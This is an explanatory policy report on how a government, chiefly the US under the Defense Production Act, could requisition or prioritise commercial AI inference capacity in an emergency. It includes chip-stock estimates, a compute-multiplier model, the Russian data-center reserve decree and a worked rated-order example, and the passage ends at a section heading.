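# State requisition of commercial AI inference capacity in a national emergency

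## What it means to requisition AI serving capacity

A government requisitions AI serving capacity when it compels companies to give up the computing they use to run AI models for their users. It does this for a public purpose and normally pays for what it takes. States have requisitioned ships, factories and railways in past wars. AI serving capacity adds a complication because its parts often belong to different owners.

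### Chips, weights and users

A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called model weights, and software that calculates with them. During training, the developer runs the model over enormous amounts of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. When someone types a question into a chatbot, software splits the text into short pieces called tokens. Chips use these tokens and the weights to calculate which token is likely to come next, add it to the text, and repeat the process until the answer is complete. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with the help of other software, usually repeats this cycle far more often for one job than a chatbot does for one question.

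AI models require a great deal of simple arithmetic, so companies run them on accelerators, chips built for the purpose. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from the US company Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A serving fleet consists of the accelerators behind a service such as a chatbot, the data centers that house, power and cool them, and the software that sends each request to a free machine. Most of these accelerators can also train new models, run experiments, or run agents that write and test research code, although a fleet spread over many sites suits some of these jobs much better than others. A developer's research compute is the computing it uses for this kind of work.

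A cloud company might own 100,000 accelerators and rent them all to a separate AI developer that runs a chatbot on them. The cloud company wants its rent, and wants its hardware back in working order. The developer holds the model's weights, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to copy, and it may object to some uses of the model. The customers, who might include a hospital, a software firm or a student, mostly want the service to keep working. If the state pays the cloud company its full rent and switches the machines to other work, the cloud company loses nothing, but the developer loses its revenue and the hospital loses the chatbot. Some companies own the chips and also develop the models, as Google does when it runs its own models on its own TPUs. When separate companies do these things, taking the chips does not give the state a model to run on them.

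### Five degrees of compulsion

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), the main US law for steering industry in an emergency, contains many separate powers, some of them narrow. Public debate about state power over industry tends to focus on "commandeering", a reputation that *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a policy brief, argued overstates the Act. The same caution applies outside the United States. A state has several options between signing an ordinary contract and owning the company, and each would affect the cloud company's 100,000 accelerators differently.

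In the mildest case, the government buys capacity like any other customer. It asks the cloud company for 20,000 accelerators for six weeks, and the company may refuse, set its own price or put the government on a waiting list. The chatbot loses capacity only if the cloud company and the developer both agree to release the machines. This purchase involves no compulsion and is the baseline for judging the other cases.

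A priority order, called a "rated order" in the United States, takes away the company's freedom to refuse. The Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes this power under the apt heading "Skipping the Line". The government again asks for 20,000 accelerators, but now the company must accept the order and serve it before its unrated ones, which leaves 80,000 for the chatbot. The company still runs every machine, and the government still pays as a customer. The power is not unusual. By Baker's figure, the Defense Department alone uses the part of the Act that contains it more than 300,000 times a year. Baker says the government might also claim priority for access to cloud computing.

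Under an allocation, the government divides the capacity itself instead of acting as one buyer among many. An official might assign 40,000 accelerators to state agencies and 30,000 to hospitals and utilities, leaving 30,000 for the public chatbot. The state can therefore also decide which other customers will wait, a choice that a priority order leaves to the company. Baker regards allocation as an extraordinary tool, better kept for an armed conflict or for when another nation achieves "an AI breakout creating decisive security advantage".

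Under temporary possession, officials or a manager appointed by the state take over the data centers and decide what all 100,000 accelerators do. The cloud company keeps legal title and expects the site back when the emergency ends. This is requisition in the plainest sense. The 1950 Act originally gave the president the power to requisition private property for national defense, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the Hudson Institute. Possession also has a practical limit. The developer's weights may well be on the machines inside, but the engineers who know how to run the model work for the developer, and the state has taken over the cloud company's premises.

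State ownership has no end date. If the state buys or expropriates the cloud company, it gets the 100,000 accelerators along with the staff, electricity contracts, debts and every chip on order. The developer remains private unless the state takes it as well. Expropriation is now part of the political debate. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies and, in its subtitle, proposes leaving their owners "$20 and bus fare".

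These steps rank the state's powers by how much control they give it, regardless of how much capacity it takes. A priority order is a milder power than an allocation, but a priority order for 90,000 accelerators would hurt the chatbot's users far more than an allocation that reserved 10,000 for the state. Anyone judging a proposed takeover therefore needs to know both which power the state means to use and how much of the fleet it wants.

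### Three purposes, and the research jump

The simplest reason to take a fleet is to run existing models for public purposes. After an earthquake, agencies might want models to read aerial photographs, translate emergency calls and draft supply plans. During a cyberattack, they might want thousands of agents looking for flaws in software. According to the Hudson Institute, Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of national defense in 1994, so US law treats disaster and defense together here. Military demand for commercial models already exists. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the US Defense Department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and was starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. To run existing models, the state needs the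 fleet to keep doing what it already does, but for different users. That requires the weights and very probably the developer's staff.

A national AI research project would instead stop or shrink the chatbot and give the accelerators to researchers for experiments, for training new models and for running agents that do research. The project might have its own model weights and staff, in which case it would lack only the chips and power supply. A government might requisition these in an emergency like Baker's scenario of a foreign AI breakout.

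The remaining purpose is denial, which means keeping capacity from someone else. The target might be a hostile state that rents accelerators through front companies, a developer whose work the government thinks dangerous, or ordinary consumption during a shortage. The aim is old. President Harry Truman, quoted by the Hudson Institute, said the 1950 Act included powers to prevent hoarding and to "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods". A state that wants only denial can switch the machines off instead of running them.

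Of these purposes, only research could cause a research jump, a sudden rise in the computing available for AI research. The size of the jump is the compute multiplier, *m*: research compute after the requisition divided by research compute before it. Let *R* be the number of accelerators a project already has, *A* the size of the serving fleet, and *f* the share of the fleet that the state redirects to research. If all the chips are alike and the project can use every one of them, then

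*m* = (*R* + *fA*) / *R* = 1 + *fA*/*R*

For the fleet of 100,000 accelerators the formula gives these multipliers:

| Accelerators the project already has | 10% of the fleet redirected | 40% redirected | Whole fleet redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 1.025 | 1.1 | 1.25 |

The increase in computing depends as much on what the recipient already has as on the size of the requisitioned fleet. A small public laboratory would have eleven times as much computing as before, while a leading developer with 400,000 research accelerators would gain a quarter. The multiplier *m* measures only the increase in chips, so research may speed up by much less.

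When the state runs existing models for defense or disaster relief, *f* is zero and *m* stays at 1, however many accelerators it takes. *m* could even fall below 1 if the developer moved some of its research chips to serve the customers it had lost capacity for. Denial does not raise *m* either. It can lower the target's own multiplier, which may put the state's researchers further ahead, but it does not speed up their work.

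A borderline case arises when the state leaves the model unchanged and runs it as thousands of agents doing AI research. No training takes place, and an engineer monitoring the machines would see ordinary inference. The accelerators still count toward *m*, because chips are classified by their use and these are used for research. A government could move them from disaster relief to research agents within a single requisition, without changing the hardware.

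### Whether any government has done it

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have requisitioned an AI serving fleet, but one could have done so without it becoming public. A classified order might go unreported, and a requisition in China or another country with little open reporting could easily escape notice abroad.

The nearest known case is in Russia. On November 2, 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree requiring owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that the decree followed Ukrainian drone strikes in October on data centers of the Russian companies Yandex, Sber and VK. Owners had ten days to set the reserve aside. A government subcommission decides when to call on the reserve and sets a maximum price, and owners must then provide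 it within a day, according to Открытые системы's *Частные ЦОДы обязали зарезервировать 10% мощностей для нужд государства* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state* also reports the one-day limit.

This is allocation. A cloud company with 100,000 accelerators would have to hold 10,000 of them ready. The requirement is backed by a threat of possession. The Russian digital ministry warned operators that the state could temporarily manage their sites if they refused, according to CNews' *Дата-центры могут передать под временное управление за отказ резервировать мощности* (2026), which cited unnamed sources of the newspaper *Vedomosti*. The ministry was also preparing guidance that would treat clearing space as force majeure, an outside event that excuses a company from its contract.

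Unlike the requisition of an AI fleet, the Russian measure applies to data centers of every kind, and its purpose is to keep some 900 online services on an official "white list" running, with no mention of AI research. It was also unfinished, since the rules for the subcommission had not yet been approved on November 24, according to ServerNews' *Российские ЦОД просят клиентов самим определить, какие ресурсы они отдадут* (2026).

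Even so, it had already caused conflict between data center owners and their customers. Russian data centers are close to full, so in practice most of the reserve has to come from racks already in use. ServerNews reported that two operators, Datahouse and Key Point, had written to ask clients which racks they would give up, and had warned that they would choose for any client who did not reply. Clients would pay no rent while they were without their racks, but would get no discount for agreeing in advance. Other operators sent no such letters, because their contracts constrained them and because the decree puts the duty on the data center, not its tenants.

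American officials have used emergency powers on matters related to AI computing but, as far as public reporting shows, have not yet taken any computing capacity. Some of these measures concern electricity. Two determinations that President Donald Trump issued under the Defense Production Act in April 2026 cover the grid and large-scale energy infrastructure (Sofi, 2026, *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*). An emergency order in October allowed a power distributor to direct "large-load customers" to back-up supplies, which could affect data centers (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). A data center switched to back-up power under such an order would still keep its chips.

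Other episodes amount to pressure on companies. In February, the Pentagon made a demand of Anthropic, with the Act as background (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

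In November the *Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had considered using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board into bringing back Jensen Huang as chief executive. One unnamed official said the law could make Nvidia shift production toward military projects. That would have redirected new chips without affecting those already installed. A Defense Department official said the conversations "never happened" (Cook 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

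## How much computing a state could redirect

A government needs to know what a serving fleet contains before it decides how much to take. Public estimates of the world's AI chips are fairly good by owner and country, less good by the company that uses them, and poor by purpose. On current figures, redirecting 60% of a leading US developer's serving capacity to research would raise that developer's research compute by between a quarter and two-thirds. Much of the uncertainty arises because companies rarely publish the share of their computing that already goes to research.

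### The stock of chips

Most published figures on AI computing capacity come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. AI chips differ widely in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It converts each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's (*AI Chip Owners*). One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

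According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a firm that assembles servers, and installation can take months. A state could also seize uninstalled chips, but it couldn't use them for research until someone installed them.

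The stock has grown a lot since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would add another 33 million and bring the total above 50 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch AI's figures for July 2026, in which more than 60 very large data centers, some of them unfinished, represented about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. As a rough check, that implies a stock of about 44 million, though counting unfinished sites probably inflates it.

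Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e (90% range 4.3 to 5.9 million) and Meta 2.3 million (90% range 1.9 to 2.8 million). By subtraction, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly 7 million.

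These figures are estimates, since no public register of chips exists. For Nvidia's products, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It divides that revenue among the big buyers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the buyers' capital spending.

Epoch AI separately used customs records to estimate where chips ended up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The 72% located in the United States only partly overlaps with the 71% owned by five US companies, because US companies also run data centers abroad and other owners run data centers in the United States.

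### The developers' fleets

An order to take "OpenAI's chips" would mostly reach chips that belong to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies, so the owner figures do not show how much each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
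|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip stock and an estimated share of it |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's memo about its electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip stock and an estimated share of it |
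| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about two large sites |

The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted the power into chips using the mix of products Nvidia was selling as the fleet grew. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. The Anthropic figure is based on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the range because OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. For Meta, the main uncertainty is how the company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that select posts and ads. Epoch AI admits that its estimate of this split is "vibe-sy".

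The five fleets add up to about 6.1 million H100e, between 38% and 51% of the chips then running. Much of the remainder ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), and AI for images, biology and robotics. Meta's recommendation systems alone probably used about 800,000 H100e. A government that wanted chips quickly might prefer to take them from recommendation systems rather than from a chatbot, because worse-targeted advertising would harm the public less than losing a service that hospitals rely on.

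The table is also almost a year old, and some capacity has since passed from one company to another. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center near Memphis, about 280,000 H100e, to Anthropic. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025.

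Company filings are of limited help in estimating this capacity because they mostly report dollar amounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing showed $895.4 billion in computing commitments. That figure covers future contracts, so it does not show how many chips a state could take today.

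### How much already goes to research

A developer uses a share *r* of its computing for research, including training, and the remaining 1 − *r* to serve users. If *r* is high, there is little left for the state to redirect.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, which makes *r* about 0.69. In 2025 OpenAI's computing was split roughly evenly between inference and other uses, so *r* fell to about 0.5. Epoch AI's figures are not fully consistent, because its analysis of whether AI companies can become profitable assumes that 40% of OpenAI's computing goes to inference, which would put *r* at 0.6.

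Training's share of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025 was also about 0.6. Epoch AI used a reported $4.1 billion for training and estimated inference at $2.7 billion, the 60% of the company's $4.5 billion revenue left after a reported gross margin of 40%. This method treats every cost of delivering the product as computing, and it relies on projections made shortly before the year ended.

The evidence is weaker for the other three developers. Epoch AI used Google's research spending to make a weak estimate of about 1 million H100e for research at DeepMind, which would again make *r* about 0.6.

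These ratios may already be out of date, because revenue has grown quickly. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2025 margin of 40%, serving those customers would have cost $10.2 billion, more than Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter, so the margin must have risen. A margin of 60% would imply an *r* of about 0.32, and a margin of 80% would imply about 0.66. The public accounts are therefore consistent with Anthropic devoting either a third or two-thirds of its computing to research.

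All these values also measure spending, but a state would requisition chips. If a developer rents its newest and most expensive chips for research and serves users on older ones, inference will account for a different share of its spending than of its computing.

### What the state would have to leave

No government could redirect the whole serving fleet. Some of it is outside the United States, where US orders may have no effect. Excluding China, which has 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, about 80% of the rest is in the United States. The locations of the leading developers' serving fleets are not fully public, so this share is only a proxy, but it suggests that a US requisition could reach about four-fifths of those fleets.

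Other capacity serves customers the state would want to protect, such as hospitals, utilities and government agencies. These customers use the same models as everyone else, often through another firm's software. The company that runs the chips may see only that firm's account and not know that a hospital is using it. No public estimate separates this work from the rest, so officials would have to reserve some capacity for it or ask every intermediary who its customers are.

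A serving fleet also needs spare machines, because users send more requests at some hours than at others. If the state took the spare machines, the service would run normally at quiet times and fail at busy ones. The state could instead borrow them overnight for research jobs that can stop and restart. People outside the companies do not know how many spare machines there are, because Epoch AI counts all the chips available to a developer without estimating how heavily they are used.

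A developer does not control all the chips that run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and Microsoft does the same with OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that such services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and that Microsoft's service might use computing equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. An order addressed only to the developer would not cover these chips, so the state would also need to address one to the cloud company.

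Some of the remaining chips will suit research better than others. A large training run needs many accelerators with fast connections between them, while thousands of small experiments or research agents can run at scattered sites. Some companies' fleets are much more concentrated than others. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e on one campus in Indiana, about 40% of its total, and SpaceXAI had about 90% of its computing at two neighboring sites. The record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

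The simplest way to allow for all this is a discount factor, *e*, the average usefulness for research of a redirected chip compared with one already in the research fleet. If *e* is 0.7, ten redirected chips do the work of seven research chips. The H100e unit does not capture the whole problem, because it measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and connections. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore better at serving users than their H100e count indicates, and users would lose more serving capacity than that count suggests if the state took them.

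### The multiplier for one developer

The basic formula for the compute multiplier is *m* = 1 + *fA*/*R*, where *f* is the share of the serving fleet that the state redirects. For a developer with *C* accelerators in total, the research fleet *R* is *rC* and the serving fleet *A* is (1 − *r*)*C*. With each redirected chip discounted by *e*, the formula becomes:

*m* = 1 + *ef*(1 − *r*)*C* / *rC* = 1 + *ef*(1 − *r*)/*r*

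The result depends only on the three ratios, not on the size of the company. For example, a developer with 1 million H100e that uses 400,000 of them for research has *r* = 0.4. If the state redirects 60% of the other 600,000, research gains 360,000 chips, which at *e* = 0.7 are equivalent to 252,000 research chips. Research compute rises from 400,000 to the equivalent of 652,000, so *m* = 1.63.

An *f* of 0.6 is what remains if 80% of the serving fleet is in the United States and the state exempts a quarter of that for protected customers and busy hours. Both *f* and *e* are assumptions that nobody has measured. The table varies them along with *r*:

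| Case | *r* | *f* | *e* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.63 |
| OpenAI's split in 2025 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.42 |
| Anthropic's split in 2025 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.28 |
| Low case | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| High case | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.53 |

In the low case, the state exempts more than half of the domestic fleet, and each chip moved to research loses half its usefulness. In the high case, the state takes every domestic serving chip, nearly all of them suit research, and the developer had been using only a third of its computing for research. A government would have trouble defending a decision to cut off every domestic user, so the high case is better read as an upper limit than as a plan.

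Whatever powers the state uses, *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, the value it would reach if the state took the entire serving fleet and every chip were perfectly suited to research. A developer that already devotes half its computing to research could therefore at most double its research computing. The worked example uses an *r* below every published estimate for 2024 and 2025, so its result of 1.63 is on the high side for those years, although it may suit 2026 if serving has grown faster than research.

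### Pooling several developers

The state could get a larger multiplier by combining companies. If four equal developers each had the ratios in the worked example, and the state pooled their research fleets and the redirected part of their serving fleets, the joint project would have 4 × 1.63, or about 6.5, times the research compute of any one developer.

Most of that increase comes from the existing research fleets, which supply 4 of the 6.5, not from redirected inference capacity. If the state left the other three developers' research alone and gave one developer the redirected serving capacity of all four, that developer's multiplier would be 1 + 4 × 0.63, or about 3.5. In either case, total research compute across the four companies grows by only 63%. Pooling puts the chips under one management, which may help a project a lot if it needs one very large training run, but it ends the other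 three developers' separate research.

The estimates for the five real developers are similar. Suppose half of their 6.1 million H100e went to research at the end of 2025, as at OpenAI. With *f* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.7, the serving fleets would yield the equivalent of about 1.3 million research chips. Adding these to the roughly 870,000 H100e OpenAI had in research would raise its research compute about 2.5-fold. A project that also absorbed all five research fleets would have about five times OpenAI's original research compute.

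Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, reached a similar ratio by a different method. They estimated that consolidating US computing, with no new construction, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it would otherwise have. Their much larger main scenario also included government-backed investment at the Apollo program's peak share of US GDP, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today. In that scenario, the project would have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed.

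Those 27 million chips are about 20 times the 1.3 million that the five serving fleets might have yielded at the end of 2025. Even if the fleets have tripled since, they would yield about 4 million. Requisitioning inference capacity would therefore give a state far fewer chips than a national project on the Apollo scale, but the requisitioned chips already exist and have power, whereas Berg and Ho's project would have had to wait for more than two years of chip production.

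Part of Berg and Ho's estimate is already out of date. If 72% of a world stock of 44 million H100e is in the United States, the country held over 30 million by July 2026, almost 18 months before the date in their projection. They counted only Nvidia's sales and left out Google's TPUs, which explains some of the difference. Their electricity estimate now looks too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, apparently by assuming that chips working at 40% of their peak speed draw 40% of their power. At the efficiency Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's GB200, a 2025 chip, the same computing would need about 22 gigawatts. Later chips will need less power, but supplying it could still delay a new project more than Berg and Ho expected, which makes existing data centers more attractive to a state that needs computing quickly.

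Berg and Ho note that a national project might start during a war over Taiwan, when Nvidia could struggle to supply hardware. The project would then buy fewer new chips, and taking over installed ones might be the only quick way to expand it.

### How the government could obtain the inventory

Outside estimates are good enough to judge whether a requisition is worth considering, but not to decide which buildings to send orders to. The US government can already seek more detail under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when these are needed to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support national defense, and a survey of accelerators fits that description well. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.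 The fine is too small to deter a large cloud company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

President Joe Biden used the Act in this way for AI. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report, among other things, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not completed the rule when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The rescission did not change Section 705, so a president could issue similar requirements again.

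A repeat of the Biden order would give officials only part of the information they need for a requisition. The order's initial reporting threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal connections, equal to about 50,000 H100e counting 8-bit operations. A serving fleet spread over smaller sites would have fallen below this threshold. The cluster reports also did not have to state how computing was divided between serving users and research, so officials could not have calculated *r* from them.

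To plan for requisition, officials would have to survey both the cloud company and the developer in each rental contract. The cloud company knows which chips are in which building and how they are connected, while the developer knows what the chips are doing, how heavy the load is at the busiest hour, and which customers could not go without the service. Officials would also need to repeat the survey every few months, because the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months at the current rate, and a site like Colossus 1 can pass from one developer to another in a single deal.

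## Priority orders and allocation under the Defense Production Act

Even if a government knows where the chips are, it needs legal authority to redirect them. US officials would probably turn first to Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and, in more serious cases, allocate scarce supplies. Title I very probably supports an order for a modest share of a provider's inference capacity. An order for most of that capacity would have to rely on broad language that courts have hardly tested. Title I expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

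### The two powers

Section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) sets out the main powers. The president may require that contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over any other contract. To secure that priority, he may require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities among their users, on whatever terms and in whatever amounts he thinks national defense requires.

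In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) instead treats moving a priority order ahead of other orders as the well-established power. He groups compelled acceptance with allocation because both can force a company into work it has not chosen. A company that already sells accelerator time loses little freedom when one customer's order moves to the front, but a company that has never sold it would have to enter a new business if it were made to sell it.

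Congress exempted employment contracts from the priority power, so an order can bind a cloud company but cannot stop its engineers from resigning.

The Act defines "national defense" broadly to cover military and energy programs, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, critical infrastructure protection, and directly related activities. A search for flaws in power-station software would easily qualify. A national AI research project would qualify if it served a military or homeland security program, but the government would have more trouble defending an order for research meant mainly to raise economic growth.

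To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also make two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting normal civilian distribution badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The government would probably need these findings to decide how much computing every hospital, bank and chatbot in the country may have, but an agency does not need them to buy computing for itself.

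Presidents have delegated most of this work to federal departments. Under Executive Order 13603 of 2012, the Commerce Department handles industrial goods and services not assigned to another department, which would include computing. Its rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in 15 CFR part 700. Electricity comes under separate rules. In December 2026, the Interior Department issued its own procedures for rated and allocation orders for energy, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). To obtain both a data center's chips and extra power to run them, the government might therefore need orders under two sets of rules.

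### Ratings, deadlines and refusals

A purchase order becomes a rated order when the buyer adds a priority rating, a specific delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying the order for national defense use. "As soon as possible" does not count as a delivery date. The rating is either DO or DX. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The Defense Department reserves DX for its most urgent programs.

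A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give reasons if it rejects the order. Those periods are long for an emergency, so the rules let agencies set shorter ones for emergency preparedness orders. The minimum response period is six hours if the disaster has happened and twelve hours if it is imminent.

The company may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. Its grounds for refusal are narrow, and the most obvious objection, that other customers are already using the machines, is not among them:

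| Situation | What the rules provide | Example with accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Unrated customers already hold the capacity | The company must accept | A chatbot is running on the machines |
| The company cannot deliver by the date | It must decline and offer its earliest date | The building has no power until June |
| The order would interfere with an earlier one of equal or higher rating | It must decline that date | Another agency has already claimed the machines |
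| The buyer will not meet the regular terms of sale or payment | It may decline | The agency refuses the usual deposit |
| The company does not supply the item or perform the service | It may decline | The agency wants a copy of model weights that the developer never sells |
| The item or service is only for the company's own use, with no sales in two years | It may decline | The chips run only the company's own advertising system |

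The Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order despite the optional grounds for rejecting it. Those grounds therefore protect a company against a routine order from a procurement office, but much less against an order the administration insists on.

A willful violation of Title I is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Anthropic took in $10,000 about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine would matter little to a company of its size. The prison term would probably deter most executives from refusing an order, even one that took a month of computing capacity. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would risk contempt, which is probably a more serious threat to a large firm than the fine.

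### One month of accelerator time

Suppose the Defense Department wants 20,000 accelerators throughout April, or 14.4 million accelerator-hours, to search its logistics software for security flaws. The accelerators belong to the cloud company from the earlier example, whose 100,000 accelerators all run one developer's chatbot.

The department must first connect the job to a program that qualifies as national defense, which is easy here. A contracting officer then sends the cloud company a DO order on a Monday in early March, for delivery on April 1. The company must answer within three weeks, which leaves it about a week to prepare. A DX order would have required an answer a week sooner.

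The company accepts the order because its lawyers find no ground to refuse. The company rents out accelerators every day, the department accepts its standard terms, and no other agency has a claim on the machines. The developer's contract covers the whole fleet, but it is not a ground for refusal because it is unrated.

The rules require a company to displace other work only as far as needed to meet the delivery date. If 5,000 new accelerators come into service in March, the cloud company can use those first and take only 15,000 from the developer. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers for anything it needs to fill the order. A manufacturer of network switches, for example, would have to serve the cloud company ahead of its unrated customers, even though it never dealt with the government.

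On April 1 the developer's fleet shrinks from 100,000 accelerators to 85,000. If the chatbot needs 95,000 at its busiest hour, the service works normally at night but is 10,000 accelerators short in the afternoon. The developer decides which users have to wait, and would probably limit free users first and then slow down some paying ones. Those paying users could easily include a hospital that reaches the model through another firm's software.

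Nothing in the rated order protects the hospital. An agency could put a rating on the hospital's own contract for the service if it knew about the contract and could tie it to emergency preparedness. The developer could ask the Commerce Department for an exception for unusual hardship, but the request would not suspend the order. Suing the cloud company for the missing machines would also be difficult, since the Act gives companies some immunity when a rated order makes them break another contract.

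At the end of April the department pays its bill, and the 15,000 accelerators go back to the chatbot.

In this example the department rents bare machines and supplies its own software. If it wanted to use the developer's model, it would need to place a rated order with the developer for the model's outputs. The developer would then serve the department's requests before everyone else's, on whatever machines it chose. This kind of order would be simpler and quicker for disaster relief. A research project that wanted to train its own models would need the bare machines, so it would place its order with the cloud company.

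### Computing as a service, a facility or a material

The Act's definitions are broad enough to cover most of a serving fleet, although it never mentions cloud computing or AI models. "Facilities" include buildings of nearly every kind and services relating to their use, so a data center is a facility. "Services" include any effort needed to develop, produce, deliver or use an industrial resource or a critical technology item, or needed for other national defense programs. Renting out accelerators and running a model for a customer both fit this definition.

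Practice supports this reading. Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use the priority power to buy software and IT services, and he regards the power to move the government to the front of Anthropic's queue as well established. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, takes a similar view, and his policy brief also suggested a priority claim on cloud access. President Biden used the Act to demand reports from AI developers, which makes it even harder to argue that AI lies outside the Act. But his order relied on the information powers in Title VII, so it set no precedent for compelling a company to serve anyone.

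The classification also matters for large takeovers, because Congress required findings of scarcity and hardship only before the government controls the civilian distribution of a "material", not of services or facilities. Government lawyers could therefore argue that computing time is a service and that the president may allocate it without those findings. The companies would reply that accelerators are materials, and that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use. The companies probably have the better argument, because Executive Order 13603 treats applicable services as part of the material in its procedure for a cabinet secretary to make the findings and obtain the president's approval.

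Model weights are harder to classify. The Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information ancillary to the use of other materials, and weights are, loosely speaking, information that makes a chip useful. A developer would object that the weights are its most valuable asset and not ancillary to anything else.

### Orders for something a company does not sell

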